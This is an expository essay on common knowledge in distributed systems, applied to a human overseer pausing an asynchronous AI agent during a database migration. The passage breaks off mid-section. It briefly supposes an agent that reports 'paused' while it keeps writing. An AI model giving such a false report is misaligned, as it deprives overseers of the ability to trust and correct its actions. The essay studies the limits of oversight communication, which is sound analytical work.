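# Can an overseer and an AI agent ever share common knowledge of intent?

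## The overseer, the agent and what common knowledge means

A fact is common knowledge among several parties when all of them know it, all of them know that all of them know it, and so on without end. Philosophers first used the idea to explain conventions. Game theorists then adopted it, and computer scientists use it to work out what machines on a network can agree on. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the usual example of traffic lights: a driver who knows what red and green mean has no reason to feel safe unless she also knows that the other drivers know it and follow the rule. A similar question arises between an AI agent and the person supervising it when they can communicate only by messages and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

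Suppose a company has an AI agent move its customer database to a new system overnight. The agent copies tables, converts old records to the new format and deletes the originals as it goes. The overseer is the person who instructs the agent and may approve, correct or stop its actions. She is away from her desk, and her phone reception is intermittent. She can send three commands, "proceed", "pause" and "stop", and the agent sends back short reports. The agent does not wait for her between commands. It is asynchronous, meaning that it keeps acting while messages between them are in transit or unread.

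At 02:00 the overseer notices that a batch of addresses has come out garbled. She sends "pause", meaning to repair the addresses by hand. If the agent is still writing to the same table, each of them can overwrite the other's changes, so she waits for a report that the agent has paused. Even then, her repairs may not be safe. A half-migrated database cannot serve customers in the morning, so the company may have told the agent to resume by itself at 03:00 unless it knows that she is working on the data. The agent knows that it sent the report, but not whether she received it. If the report was lost, she is still waiting and the agent can safely resume. If it arrived, she is editing, and resuming would wreck her repairs. The agent needs to know that she knows about the pause, and before she commits to an hour of repairs, she needs to know that the agent knows this. She can reply "got it, editing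 now", but then she doesn't know whether the agent received her message.

Under a simpler rule, the agent stays paused until "proceed" arrives, so the overseer doesn't have this particular worry. But if one "proceed" goes missing, the database will still be down when the office opens. This report uses the simpler rule from here on because it makes the bookkeeping easier.

### Runs, views and knowledge

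*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), which is about processors on a network, provides the standard way to define exactly what each party knows. A run is one complete possible history of the overseer, the agent and their messages. A point is a run together with a time. At every point each party has a view, which is all the information available to it at that moment. The overseer's view consists of the messages she has sent and received and the reading of her clock. The agent's view consists of its own messages and clock and whatever it can see of the database. A party knows a fact p at a point if p holds at every point of every run where its view would be the same. Kₒ(p) means that the overseer knows p, and Kₐ(p) means that the agent knows p.

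Knowledge in this sense depends on what could have happened as much as on what did. The agent may have paused at 02:01 without the overseer knowing it, because her phone would look the same if "pause" had never arrived. The definition also rules out knowing something false, since the actual point is always among the points that a party must consider, so an overseer who wrongly assumes that the agent has paused believes it but doesn't know it.

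This definition of knowledge doesn't require a mind. Fagin and colleagues describe knowledge as an external notion that a system's designer ascribes to its parts, and they are willing to ascribe it to wires. A party need not be able to compute what it knows or answer questions about it. It "knows" every logical consequence of its view, which no real person or program does. This assumption strengthens impossibility results, because if a party that draws every conclusion from everything it has seen still lacks some piece of knowledge, one that draws fewer conclusions from the same view lacks it too. What goes into the view is a modelling choice. Halpern and Moses mostly use the party's complete history, so that it never forgets anything, but they also allow the view to be the party's current state. If the view is the current state, an agent that has dropped the text of an instruction from its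 working memory may no longer know what it knew an hour earlier.

Five runs are enough to illustrate the definitions. We assume that both clocks are right and that any message that arrives takes exactly one minute, so the only uncertainty is which messages arrived. We consider each run at 02:30 and write p for "the agent is paused".

| Run | What has happened by 02:30 | Is the agent paused? | The agent cannot tell it from | The overseer cannot tell it from |
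|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet run | The overseer has sent nothing | No | Run 0 | – |
| Run 0 | She sent "pause"; it did not arrive | No | Quiet run | Run 1 |
| Run 1 | "Pause" arrived; the agent's report did not | Yes | Run 2 | Run 0 |
| Run 2 | The report arrived; her acknowledgement did not | Yes | Run 1 | Run 3 |
| Run 3 | The acknowledgement arrived as well | Yes | – | Run 2 |

In run 1 the agent knows p, but the overseer does not, because she cannot rule out run 0. In run 2 both know p, but the agent cannot rule out run 1, where the overseer does not know p, so it does not know that she knows p. In run 3 the agent does know that the overseer knows p, but she cannot rule out run 2, so she does not know that the agent knows that she knows p.

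### From "everyone knows" to common knowledge

Write E(p) for "everyone knows p", which for two parties is Kₒ(p) and Kₐ(p) together. E²(p) is E(E(p)), everyone knows that everyone knows p, and Eᵏ(p) has the phrase "everyone knows that" k times over. Common knowledge, C(p), is all of these at once:

C(p) = E(p) and E²(p) and E³(p) and so on, for every level.

Each level implies the ones below it but need not imply the one above. In run 2 of the table, E(p) holds but E²(p) fails, and in run 3, E²(p) holds but E³(p) fails.

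This can be checked with a graph that links two runs whenever at least one party cannot tell them apart. Halpern and Moses show that Eᵏ(p) holds at a point exactly when p holds at every point within k links of it, and that C(p) holds exactly when p holds at every point that can be reached by any finite number of links. The five runs form a single chain, from the quiet run through runs 0, 1 and 2 to run 3. Run 0, where the agent is still working, is three links from run 3, so the third level, E³(p), fails in run 3. Run 0 can be reached from every run in the chain, so C(p) holds in none of them, and another delivered acknowledgement would only put run 0 one link further away. Whether a better-designed exchange could break the chain is a question the impossibility theorems address. A fact that is true at every point of every run, however, is common knowledge from the start. In the example, one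 such fact is the rule that a paused agent stays paused until "proceed" arrives.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full account of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), where he argued that a practice is a convention only if certain facts about it are common knowledge in the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces a first mathematical treatment to a 1967 report by Morris Friedell. It also notes that Lewis later regretted the term because his analysis was about reasons to believe, which don't guarantee that the belief is true.

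Economists use the mathematical definition from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The possible states are divided into blocks for each party, who knows which block contains the true state but can't tell the states within a block apart. Overlapping blocks from different parties are then merged until no two overlap. A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout the merged block that contains the true state. In the table, the agent's blocks are the quiet run with run 0, run 1 with run 2, and run 3 alone. The overseer's are the quiet run alone, run 0 with run 1, and run 2 with run 3. Merging them produces one block containing all five runs, which matches the result from the chain. Aumann used the definition to prove that two people with the same prior probabilities must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. If each merely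 knows the other's current probability, the two probabilities can differ.

### How telling people what they already know can inform them

The muddy children puzzle is the usual example of how levels beyond the first or two can make a practical difference, and it works with just two children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks if either of them knows whether their own forehead is muddy, and he repeats the question as often as he likes. The children reason well, and they answer truthfully and at the same moment.

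Alice and Bob both say no to the first question and yes to the second. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud on it. Their father had said that at least one of them was muddy, so Bob would have known that he was the muddy one and answered yes to the first question. He answered no, so Alice concludes that she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way from Alice's answer.

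Without the father's statement, the children never work out that they are muddy, however often he asks, even though each sees a muddy face and so already knows that at least one of them is muddy. If Alice were clean, Bob would see a clean face, have no reason to think that anyone was muddy, and say no. He also says no if she is muddy, so she learns nothing from his answer.

The father's announcement gives the children a level of knowledge they lacked. Before he speaks, both know m, the fact that at least one child is muddy, so E(m) holds. But Alice thinks that she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and would not know m. She therefore does not know that Bob knows m, and E²(m) fails. In the chain, the case in which both children are clean is two links from the truth. The announcement removes that case and gives the children every level at once, although two would have been enough.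 With three muddy children, E²(m) holds before the father speaks, but they lack E³(m). Halpern and Moses give the general rule that k muddy children start with level k − 1 and need level k.

How the father tells the children matters as much as what he tells them. If he had taken each child aside in secret and told them the same thing, it would not have helped them. Fagin and colleagues add a variant in which the children do not trust each other and have hidden microphones on one another, so each overhears what the father privately tells the other. Each then knows that both were told. With only two children, this is just enough to solve the puzzle, but it is not common knowledge. Alice does not know about Bob's microphone, so she considers it possible that Bob does not know she was told. E²(m) therefore holds, but E³(m) does not.

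The puzzle also depends on knowledge the children already share. If Alice is not sure that Bob is telling the truth when he says no, she cannot conclude anything from his answer. She must also know that he heard the father and can follow the argument. With more children, each must also know that the others know these things, and so on for several levels, so it is natural to assume that all this is common knowledge. The father's announcement then creates new common knowledge by building on common knowledge the children already have.

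In Aumann's everyday example, an event becomes common knowledge between two people when both are present as it happens and see each other there. The overseer's text message is closer to the father's private word, because only the agent receives it and the overseer does not see the agent receive it. Halpern and Moses remark that it is not obvious how to imitate presence, or a public announcement, by passing messages.

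### The fixed point and the induction rule

The definition of C(p) as an endless list invites an objection. Nobody has time to learn infinitely many facts, so how could anyone come to have common knowledge? The children do not climb the levels one at a time. After the father speaks they are in a situation with a peculiar property: everyone in it knows that m is true and knows that they are all in this situation. That property can serve as a definition:

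C(p) = E(p and C(p)).

In words, p is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both that p is true and that p is common knowledge. Common knowledge appears on both sides because C(p) is a fixed point, meaning that putting it into the blank in "everyone knows that p and …" gives C(p) back. The equation's other solutions include a contradiction, because nobody can know a contradiction, and C(p and q) for any further fact q. Common knowledge of p is the greatest solution, the one that every other solution implies.

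The equation implies the list. If everyone knows that p and C(p) hold, then everyone knows p, which is E(p). Everyone also knows C(p), and since C(p) implies E(p), everyone knows that everyone knows p. Repeating this step gives the third level and every later one. For knowledge as defined above, the list and the fixed point are equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in more general settings the fixed point is stronger than the list, and the difference matters for some of the weaker kinds of shared knowledge.

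The fixed point also implies that neither the overseer nor the agent can have common knowledge before the other, because C(p) holds only if both know that it holds.

To prove that something is common knowledge one uses the induction rule. Suppose that, at every point of every run, whenever some fact q holds, everyone knows both q and p. Then whenever q holds, p is common knowledge:

if q implies E(q and p) at every point, then q implies C(p) at every point.

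The rule holds because each level of knowledge leads to the next. When q holds, everyone knows p, which is the first level. Everyone also knows q, and knows that q implies E(p), because that implication holds in every run. So everyone knows E(p), which is the second level, and the same step can be repeated without limit. For the children, q is "our father has said m aloud in front of us both". Whenever that is true, both children know that it is true and know m, so m is common knowledge. In the database example, "the agent has received 'pause'" does not satisfy the condition for q, because in run 1 it is true and the overseer does not know it. "It is 02:30" does satisfy the condition, assuming both clocks are right, so the time is common knowledge between the overseer and the agent.

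Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) argue in *Common knowledge revisited* that the infinite list is not the source of the trouble with common knowledge. Any real device has finitely many possible states, and Michael Fischer and Neil Immerman showed that common knowledge in such a system is the same as Eᵏ for some large enough k. The impossibility results still hold there, so the difficulty must lie in how the parties communicate.

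### Three kinds of channel

What the overseer and the agent can come to know depends on how the link between them may affect a message. There are three cases.

On a lossy channel, any message may fail to arrive. Halpern and Moses describe such a channel by two conditions. First, at any moment, it is possible that no more messages will get through. Second, a party that has received nothing for some period must consider it possible that none of its own messages arrived during that period either. The overseer's phone is like this if texts are lost when there is no signal.

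If the phone company instead stores each text and keeps trying until the phone is back in range, the link becomes an asynchronous channel, in which every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on the delay. When the overseer hears nothing back, she can still be sure that the agent will receive "pause", but she can never say by when. By the time it arrives, the agent may have deleted the originals of the table she wanted to save.

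On a bounded-delay channel, every message arrives within a known time, though the exact delay may be uncertain. Suppose the company buys a dedicated link that delivers every message within five seconds. This is a large improvement in practice, because an agent that converts a thousand records a second will convert at most five thousand more before it receives "pause", and five seconds after sending the command the overseer knows that it has arrived. Whether the overseer and the agent also gain common knowledge depends on the remaining uncertainty about the delay and on their clocks.

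### An honest agent, for now

So far p has been a fact about the agent's behaviour, but the facts that matter most in oversight are often about intent, meaning what a party is set to do and why. The overseer's intent is what she meant an instruction to achieve. She sent "pause" so that she could repair addresses by hand, and an agent that stops writing to the address table but keeps deleting originals elsewhere may or may not be doing what she wanted. The agent's intent is the aim that governs its actions. When it reports "paused, will wait for you", she wants to know whether it is set to wait.

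We assume for now that the agent is honest and that its intent can be read from its own state. The agent then always knows its intent and reports only intents it has. We can therefore treat "the agent intends to wait" as the same kind of fact as "the agent is paused", and the channel is the only remaining obstacle to common knowledge.

The overseer's knowledge in run 2 depends on this assumption. The table could include one more run, in which the agent receives "pause", reports that it has paused and goes on writing. If the overseer's view in that run is the same as in run 2, then in run 2 she no longer knows that the agent is paused, even though it is and its report was true. One such run is enough to remove her knowledge, however unlikely it is. The assumption applies to the results about channels and clocks, but not to the question of what it takes to know an intent.

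## Why lost or delayed messages cannot create common knowledge

In the chain of five runs, delivering one more acknowledgement never gave the overseer and the agent common knowledge that the agent was paused. On a channel that can lose messages, no exchange can create this common knowledge, however long or well designed. Sending every message ten times, for example, would still fail. Computer scientists knew the core of this result before anyone stated it in terms of knowledge, and they explained it with a story about two generals.

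### The coordinated attack problem

The story of the two generals comes from Jim Gray's *Notes on Data Base Operating Systems*, a 1978 paper on how databases handle transactions. When a bank transfer moves money between accounts on two machines, for example, either both machines must record it or neither must. In a review of the paper, Lomet (2000) recalls that it was the first to explain in one place how databases commit transactions, keep them from interfering with each other and recover from failures. Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, traces the problem itself to a 1975 paper that used a different name for it.

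Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. If both attack at the same time, they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for each crossing and may get lost or be captured. Tonight the messenger happens to get through every time. How long do the generals need to arrange the attack?

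Two generals who can communicate only by messages that might be lost can never arrange a joint attack. General A sends "attack at dawn", and General B receives it. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. A receives it, but B does not know that. B knows that A will not attack without the acknowledgement, so B needs A to confirm receiving it. However many messages arrive, the sender of the latest one does not know whether it got through.

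This shows only that one obvious procedure fails. To cover every procedure, the proof uses induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack. If none arrive, B never hears of the plan, so the generals cannot attack together. Suppose that k delivered messages are never enough, but that some procedure works with k + 1. The sender of the last message to arrive hears nothing afterwards, so that general will attack whether or not the message arrives. Since the procedure never lets one general attack alone, the other must also attack even if that message is lost. The generals would then attack together after only k delivered messages, which contradicts the assumption. So k + 1 messages are not enough either, and the same step rules out every larger number.

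Aspnes gives a version with explicit assumptions. The generals act in synchronized rounds, and each starts with a preference for attack or retreat. They must always reach the same decision within a fixed number of rounds. If they start with the same preference and no messages are lost, they must follow that preference. If any message is lost, they may agree on either option.

The proof starts from a history in which both generals prefer to attack and every message arrives, so they attack. If the last message to arrive is lost instead, its sender sees no difference and still attacks, so the other general must attack too. Removing the messages one by one leads to a history in which none arrive and both generals still attack. Next, the generals' preferences change to retreat, one general at a time. With no messages arriving, the general whose preference stays the same cannot see the other's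 change, so both still attack. Finally, the messages are restored one by one, which leads to a history in which both generals prefer to retreat, every message arrives, and they attack, which the rules forbid.

In this version, giving the generals a common clock does not help, because they already act in step. Being free to retreat whenever a message goes missing does not help them either.

The overseer and the agent would face the generals' problem under the rule that the agent resumes by itself at 03:00 unless it knows that she is working on the data. The outcome at 03:00 is good if she is editing and the agent stays paused, or if she is leaving the data alone and the agent resumes. When no messages get through, the agent resumes. The generals' proof therefore implies that texts to and from her phone cannot guarantee a good outcome unless she never edits past 03:00.

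The simpler rule, under which the agent stays paused until "proceed" arrives, avoids this problem. The agent may wait unnecessarily, but it never overwrites her repairs. She only needs to know that it has paused, and one delivered report is enough for that.

### Why acting together takes common knowledge

The induction proves that the generals cannot coordinate, but it doesn't explain why. Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, says that this impossibility was already well known by 1979 and that analyzing the problem in terms of knowledge explains it. Acting together requires common knowledge, which a channel like the messenger cannot produce.

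Halpern and Moses prove in their Proposition 4 that if two generals follow a procedure under which neither ever attacks alone, then whenever they attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking.

Let p be "both generals are attacking", and suppose p is true at some point. At any other point where A has the same view, A's procedure prescribes the same action, so A attacks there too. Since the procedure never lets one general attack alone, B also attacks there. So p holds at every point that A cannot tell from the actual one, which means A knows p. The same argument applies to B. Therefore p implies E(p) at every point of every run, and the induction rule, with p as both of its facts, shows that p implies C(p).

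The argument assumes that each party's view alone determines what it does. This still holds for an AI agent that makes some choices at random if its view includes its random draws, just as Halpern and Moses include a party's past coin tosses in its history. The assumption is more of an idealisation for a human overseer, who may act differently on two nights that look the same to her. But if she might stop editing on a whim, the company already has no guarantee about what she will do.

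Proposition 4 also assumes a guarantee without exceptions. If one run in a million may end with only one general attacking, "A attacks" no longer implies "B attacks", and the generals may not need common knowledge. A company that only needs things to go right almost every night needs a weaker guarantee than the generals do.

No finite level of knowledge is enough for the generals to guarantee a joint attack, even though they can reach any level if enough messages arrive. So not every task is like the muddy children puzzle, where level k is enough for k muddy children.

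The generals have this problem even though, as Halpern points out in writing for economists, they are on the same team. Both could receive the highest payoff for a joint attack, a lower one for no attack and the lowest for a lone attack, and the problem would be the same. Their only opponent is whatever controls the messenger. The result therefore applies in full to an agent that is honest and wants exactly what the overseer wants.

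### When messages can go missing

Halpern and Moses's Theorem 5 provides the other half of the explanation. It compares the actual run with a silent run, which has the same starting states and clock readings but in which no message has arrived by the time in question. On a lossy channel, a fact is common knowledge in the actual run at that time if and only if it is common knowledge in the silent run, so messages make no difference to what is common knowledge.

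The proof uses the fixed-point property of common knowledge, which is that if a fact is common knowledge, each party knows that it is. So if one party has the same information in two situations, the fact is common knowledge in both or in neither. In any run where messages arrive over a lossy channel, the sender of the last one to arrive hears nothing afterward, so it can't tell whether that message was delivered or lost. The same facts are therefore common knowledge in either case. Repeating this argument for each earlier message shows that the same facts would be common knowledge if no messages had arrived.

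In the database example, these deletions lead back along the chain from run 3 to run 0, where the agent is still working. The same is true if the run has a hundred acknowledgements or if the overseer and the agent use a different scheme, so no exchange of messages can make the pause common knowledge.

Facts can still become common knowledge without messages. For example, when both parties' clocks are right, the time becomes common knowledge even if no message ever arrives.

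Halpern and Moses combine these two results in Corollary 6 to settle the generals' problem. If no messages arrive, the generals do not attack, so the attack is not common knowledge in that run. Theorem 5 then implies that it is not common knowledge in any other run, and Proposition 4 implies that the generals never attack under any correct procedure.

Theorem 5 holds under any definition of knowledge, including the one in terms of views, in which a party's knowledge depends only on its history and everything it knows is true. Using a more capable agent, or one with a better memory, therefore does not help. The theorem also applies to any group of two or more, so adding a second AI system to relay messages does not help either if the links to that system can fail in the same way.

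The argument depends on the assumption that a party that has heard nothing cannot rule out that everything it sent was lost. This assumption would be false on a network that always warned the sender within a minute if a text was not delivered, because a sender who got no warning in that time would know the text had arrived. But the warning is itself a message, and a phone without a signal will not receive it.

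Sending ten copies of "pause" makes the agent much less likely to miss the command, but all ten are still lost in some run, and the chain passes through that run. The theorem does not depend on how likely each run is. Halpern explains that this is deliberate, because messages often fail due to congestion, and the probability of congestion is very hard to estimate.

### When messages arrive late

An asynchronous channel does not solve the problem, even though it loses no messages. Halpern and Moses show in Theorem 7 that the comparison with a silent run still holds when there is no limit on how long a message can take. The same proof works because it requires only that a sender who has heard nothing cannot rule out that the message is still on its way, not that the message is lost for good.

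Halpern states a stronger consequence for this case, that the delivery of a message can never become common knowledge. The overseer and the agent can have common knowledge that every message will eventually arrive, because that is true in every run, but not that a particular message has arrived.

The proof requires only that delays can outlast the time available. Unlimited delay is an idealisation, since phone companies don't keep undelivered texts forever. If a text sent at 02:00 may not arrive until after breakfast, texts cannot create common knowledge during the night's migration, even if every text is certain to arrive within a day.

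The delay also includes any time a message spends unread. Suppose the agent checks for new messages only between steps, and one step is a database query that could run for any length of time. Then the channel from the overseer to the agent is asynchronous, even if the network delivers messages instantly.

### A delay of zero or two seconds

Common knowledge can fail even when every message is sure to arrive within seconds, although limiting the delay helps a great deal in practice. Halpern and Moses show why with an example of two processors, R2 and D2. A message from R2 reaches D2 either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and this rule is common knowledge. R2 sends D2 a message that does not say when it was sent.

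As soon as the message arrives, D2 knows that R2 sent it. R2 cannot tell whether the message arrived at once, so it must wait ε seconds after sending before it knows that D2 knows. D2 knows that R2 must wait, but not when the wait began. The message may have arrived at once, in which case R2 has only just started to wait, so D2 must wait ε seconds after receiving it before it knows that R2 knows that D2 knows. If the message took ε seconds to arrive, D2's wait ends 2ε seconds after R2 sent it. R2 cannot rule this out, so it must wait 2ε seconds after sending before it knows that D2 has reached this level of knowledge.

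"R2 knows that D2 knows", repeated k times, becomes true only kε seconds after the message is sent. If ε is 2, R2 and D2 reach 30 levels in a minute and 1,800 in an hour. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so they never reach it.

The chain of runs shows why. Suppose ε is 2, R2 sent the message at second 0, the message arrived at second 2, and the time is now second 5.

| Message sent at second | Message arrives at second | Who cannot tell this run from the one below it at second 5 |
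|---|---|---|
| 0 (the actual run) | 2 | D2, which received the message at second 2 in both |
| 2 | 2 | R2, which sent the message at second 2 in both |
| 2 | 4 | D2, which received the message at second 4 in both |
| 4 | 4 | R2, which sent the message at second 4 in both |
| 4 | 6 | D2, which has received nothing so far in either |
| 6 | 6 | – |

In the last run, R2 has not sent anything by second 5, so it is not common knowledge at that time that R2 has sent the message. If R2 and D2 wait longer, the chain to such a run becomes longer but does not break. The chain would exist even if both could see the same perfectly accurate clock, because the table shows every run at second 5.

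The time R2 needs for each further level of knowledge depends on uncertainty about the delay and hardly at all on its length. If every message took at least an hour and at most an hour and two seconds, R2 would need an hour and two seconds for the first level, but still only two seconds for each level after that.

On the company's five-second link, the overseer gains 12 levels a minute, but she needs only the first. If the agent stops as soon as it receives "pause", she can begin her repairs five seconds after sending the command, without waiting for the agent to report back.

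The overseer might skip even those five seconds and act as if the pause were common knowledge from the moment she sent the command. Halpern and Moses consider processors that behave this way, with the sender assuming common knowledge when it sends a message and the receiver when it receives one. The sender's assumption may be wrong, but for no more than ε seconds. Distributed databases have the same weakness, because their machines record a new transaction at slightly different times and their records disagree during a "window of vulnerability" until the last machine has recorded it. In the migration, the overseer could spend up to five seconds editing a table that the agent was still writing to.

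### When messages can create common knowledge

R2 and D2 fail to gain common knowledge because nothing happens to both of them at the same instant. A party whose view stays the same cannot gain common knowledge, and neither party can have it before the other. Both views must therefore change at exactly the same time when a fact becomes common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe two arrangements that make this possible.

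In one case, every message takes exactly ε seconds to arrive, and this is common knowledge. When R2's message arrives, D2 knows that R2 sent it ε seconds ago. At the same instant, R2, which has been timing the message, knows that it has arrived. From then on, it is common knowledge that R2 sent the message. The delay could be a second or a year, as long as there is no doubt about its length.

The other arrangement allows the delay to vary but adds a clock that both parties share. R2 writes the sending time in the message, and every message is sure to arrive within ε seconds. When the clock reaches ε seconds past the sending time, both know that D2 must have the message, and each knows that the other can tell this from the same clock. At that moment it becomes common knowledge that R2 sent the message. The arrival time does not become common knowledge, because R2 doesn't know it unless D2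 reports it in another message.

With exact clocks and the five-second link, the overseer could send "It is 02:00:00. Pause." At 02:00:05, she and the agent would have common knowledge that she had sent the command and that the agent had received it. Even the 03:00 rule would work. If she sent a dated message at 02:50 saying she would be editing past 03:00, the agent would be sure to receive it in time, and she would know that.

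The second arrangement needs all of its conditions. If the delay has no limit, Theorem 7 applies however good the clock is. If the message does not include the time of sending, the chain in the table recurs. The two parties must also share the clock exactly, because even slight uncertainty about what the other party's clock shows makes common knowledge impossible again.

Computer scientists still design procedures for systems of this kind. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) assumes synchronised clocks and a known limit on delivery time, so that a group of machines can work in rounds. Some of the machines may crash, and those still running must all announce the same decision in the same round. Halpern reports a result by Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses that common knowledge among the machines that have not failed is necessary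 and sufficient for such simultaneous decisions.

Even here, if up to t machines may crash, the group needs t + 1 rounds to reach common knowledge and decide, including when none crashes. Halpern explains why with t = 1. Suppose every machine prefers to attack and sends this preference to the others in the first round, and all the messages arrive. Every machine now knows what the others prefer. But machine 1 cannot rule out that machine 2 crashed after sending its message to machine 1 and before sending it to machine 3. Machine 3 would then not know that they all agree, so the group must wait for the second round.

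Alpturer and colleagues look for the fastest procedures when the machines keep messages short by exchanging only part of what they know. One of their procedures takes at most one round longer to reach a decision than the fastest possible, but needs less computation and storage. A company whose several overseers and agents all had to switch over at once could use such a method if its clocks and communication links met the assumptions.

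### When timing is slightly uncertain

Real clocks and communication links are not perfectly precise. Halpern and Moses say that a system has temporal imprecision if, whatever has happened so far, everything one party went through could have happened later by some amount greater than zero, however small, without any party noticing. Their Theorem 8 states that in such a system a fact is common knowledge at any time in a run if and only if it was common knowledge at the start, so the parties can neither gain nor lose common knowledge during the run.

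The proof moves backwards through time in tiny steps. Suppose it is 02:30:00 and a shift of one millisecond would go unnoticed. Then there is a second run in which the overseer sees the same things at the same times, but everything happens to the agent one millisecond later. At 02:30:00, the overseer cannot tell the actual run from the second one. The agent's view at 02:30:00 in the second run is the same as its view at 02:29:59.999 in the actual run, so the agent cannot tell those two points apart. Two links, one through the overseer and one through the agent, therefore lead from the actual run at 02:30:00 to the actual run at 02:29:59.999.

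Each further pair of links goes back another millisecond, so if the migration began at 22:00, about 32 million links lead from 02:30 back to the start. Common knowledge requires a fact to hold at every point that any finite number of links can reach. If the agent was not paused at 22:00, it therefore cannot be common knowledge at 02:30 that it is paused. Halpern and Moses show that the links still reach the start even if the size of the shift that would go unnoticed varies from moment to moment.

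They also show that temporal imprecision arises from ordinary uncertainty about exactly when each party starts and where each message's delay falls within its known limits. If the agent started a millisecond later, with its clock a millisecond behind, messages to it could take a millisecond longer and messages from it a millisecond less. As long as the delays stayed within their limits, every message would still arrive at the same reading on the recipient's clock as before, so neither party could detect the change.

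In the earlier example, "It is 02:30" was common knowledge between the overseer and the agent because both clocks were right. By the theorem, it is no longer common knowledge if there is any uncertainty about the clocks. The two arrangements that do create common knowledge, a perfectly shared clock and an exactly known delay, are consistent with the theorem because each removes the uncertainty. But Halpern and Moses argue that practically every real system has some temporal imprecision, and conclude that, strictly speaking, common knowledge of new facts cannot be attained in practice.

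This applies to people too. The father's statement that at least one child was muddy became common knowledge on the assumption that all the children took it in at the same instant. Halpern and Moses point out that exactly when each child hears and understands him is always somewhat uncertain. Strictly speaking, then, his statement never becomes common knowledge.

### A person who has to read the message

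For a human overseer, the uncertainty is much larger than a millisecond, because the agent's report becomes part of her view only when she reads it. Suppose the report takes exactly five seconds to reach her phone. If delivery to the phone counted as receipt, the delay would be known exactly and the report would create common knowledge. But she may already be looking at the screen, or she may be making coffee and not read the report until later.

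If the overseer is certain to read every report within ten minutes, she and the agent are in the same position as R2 and D2, with an ε of ten minutes. The agent gains one level of "the agent knows that the overseer knows" every ten minutes. If she may have fallen asleep, the delay has no useful limit, and Theorem 7 applies for the rest of the night.

The company could try to create common knowledge by requiring the overseer to read every report within ten minutes, putting the sending time in each report and keeping the clocks synchronized. If everything worked perfectly, then ten minutes after each report was sent, it would be common knowledge that she had read it. But she would have to meet the deadline in every possible run, since a single run in which she dozes off is enough to prevent common knowledge. She would also have to know the exact time throughout. The definition of her view assumes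 this by including her clock's reading at every moment, which is unrealistic for someone who only checks the clock now and then.

A shared dashboard does not create common knowledge, because the overseer's view is only what she has seen of it. If the agent changes its status to "paused", she finds out the next time she looks, so the dashboard works like a message with an uncertain delay. Halpern and Moses describe a different case, in which several processors share one memory and each processor's view is exactly what that memory contains. Anything one of those processors knows is common knowledge.

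Halpern and Moses argue that only action at exactly the same instant requires common knowledge, and that few tasks are that strict. This is why databases can record transactions and people can meet for lunch even when messages may be lost or delayed. Similarly, the overseer can start her repairs a second or an hour after the agent pauses. Many tasks need only that the parties learn something within a few seconds of each other, or that each learns it eventually, and a channel that cannot create common knowledge may still be good enough for that.

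## Knowing within a time bound, eventually, or by the clock

Near the end of the migration, the overseer must point the company's website at the new database and the agent must close the old one. While only one of them has acted, the company loses some orders. It can tolerate a short gap, so the two acts need not happen at the same instant and do not require common knowledge. They may only need to happen within a few seconds of each other, or at 06:00 on each party's own clock. If a few lost orders matter little, it may even be enough that once one party acts, the other is sure to act eventually.

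Halpern and Moses define a weaker form of shared knowledge for each of these arrangements. They start from the fixed-point equation for common knowledge, C(p) = E(p and C(p)), and replace E, "everyone knows", with a condition that is easier to achieve.

### Acting within ε of each other

Eᵋ(p) holds at a given time if there is an interval of length ε, containing that time, in which each party knows p at some point. The parties need not know it at the same point. ε-common knowledge, written Cᵋ(p), is the greatest solution of

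Cᵋ(p) = Eᵋ(p and Cᵋ(p)).

The induction rule carries over. If q implies Eᵋ(q and p) at every point of every run, then q implies Cᵋ(p).

A bounded-delay channel provides this state at once. Suppose the overseer sends "switched" over the company's five-second link, and let q be "she has sent 'switched'". She knows q as soon as she sends the message, and the agent knows it at most five seconds later. So q implies E⁵(q) at every point, and by the induction rule q is ε-common knowledge with ε equal to five seconds. Similarly, R2 and D2 have ε-common knowledge of R2's message as soon as R2 sends it, although they never gain common knowledge of it.

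If the overseer switches the website as she sends the message, and the agent closes the old database when it receives the message, the two acts are at most five seconds apart. Fagin and colleagues give the same solution for generals whose messenger always arrives within ε. General A sends "attack" and attacks immediately, and General B attacks when the message arrives.

They also prove that if each party acts whenever it knows that some fact is ε-common knowledge, their acts always happen within ε of each other. Conversely, they prove that if a procedure guarantees this timing, then whenever either party acts, it is ε-common knowledge that at least one of them is acting.

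As with the levels that R2 and D2 climb, the uncertainty about the delay is what matters. If every message takes between an hour and an hour and two seconds, the overseer can wait an hour after sending before she switches the website, and the agent will close the old database within two seconds of the switch. Waiting can also help on the five-second link. If she acts two and a half seconds after sending, the agent will receive the message at most two and a half seconds before or after she acts. Halpern and Moses note that R2 and D2 can halve their interval in this way.

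ε-common knowledge lacks some properties of common knowledge. One party can know that it holds before the other does, as the overseer does while her message is on its way. It also doesn't guarantee that p is true at the moment, only that p is true at some time within ε. Suppose both clocks are right and it is two seconds before 06:00. Within a five-second interval around that time, both parties know "it is before 06:00" and both later know "it is 06:00 or later". E⁵ therefore holds of two facts that contradict each other. The trouble disappears for stable facts, which stay true once they are true, such as "she has sent 'switched'".

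### When the order matters

Acts within five seconds of each other can happen in either order. This may not matter for the website, but it does for the repairs, because the overseer must not start editing until the agent has paused.

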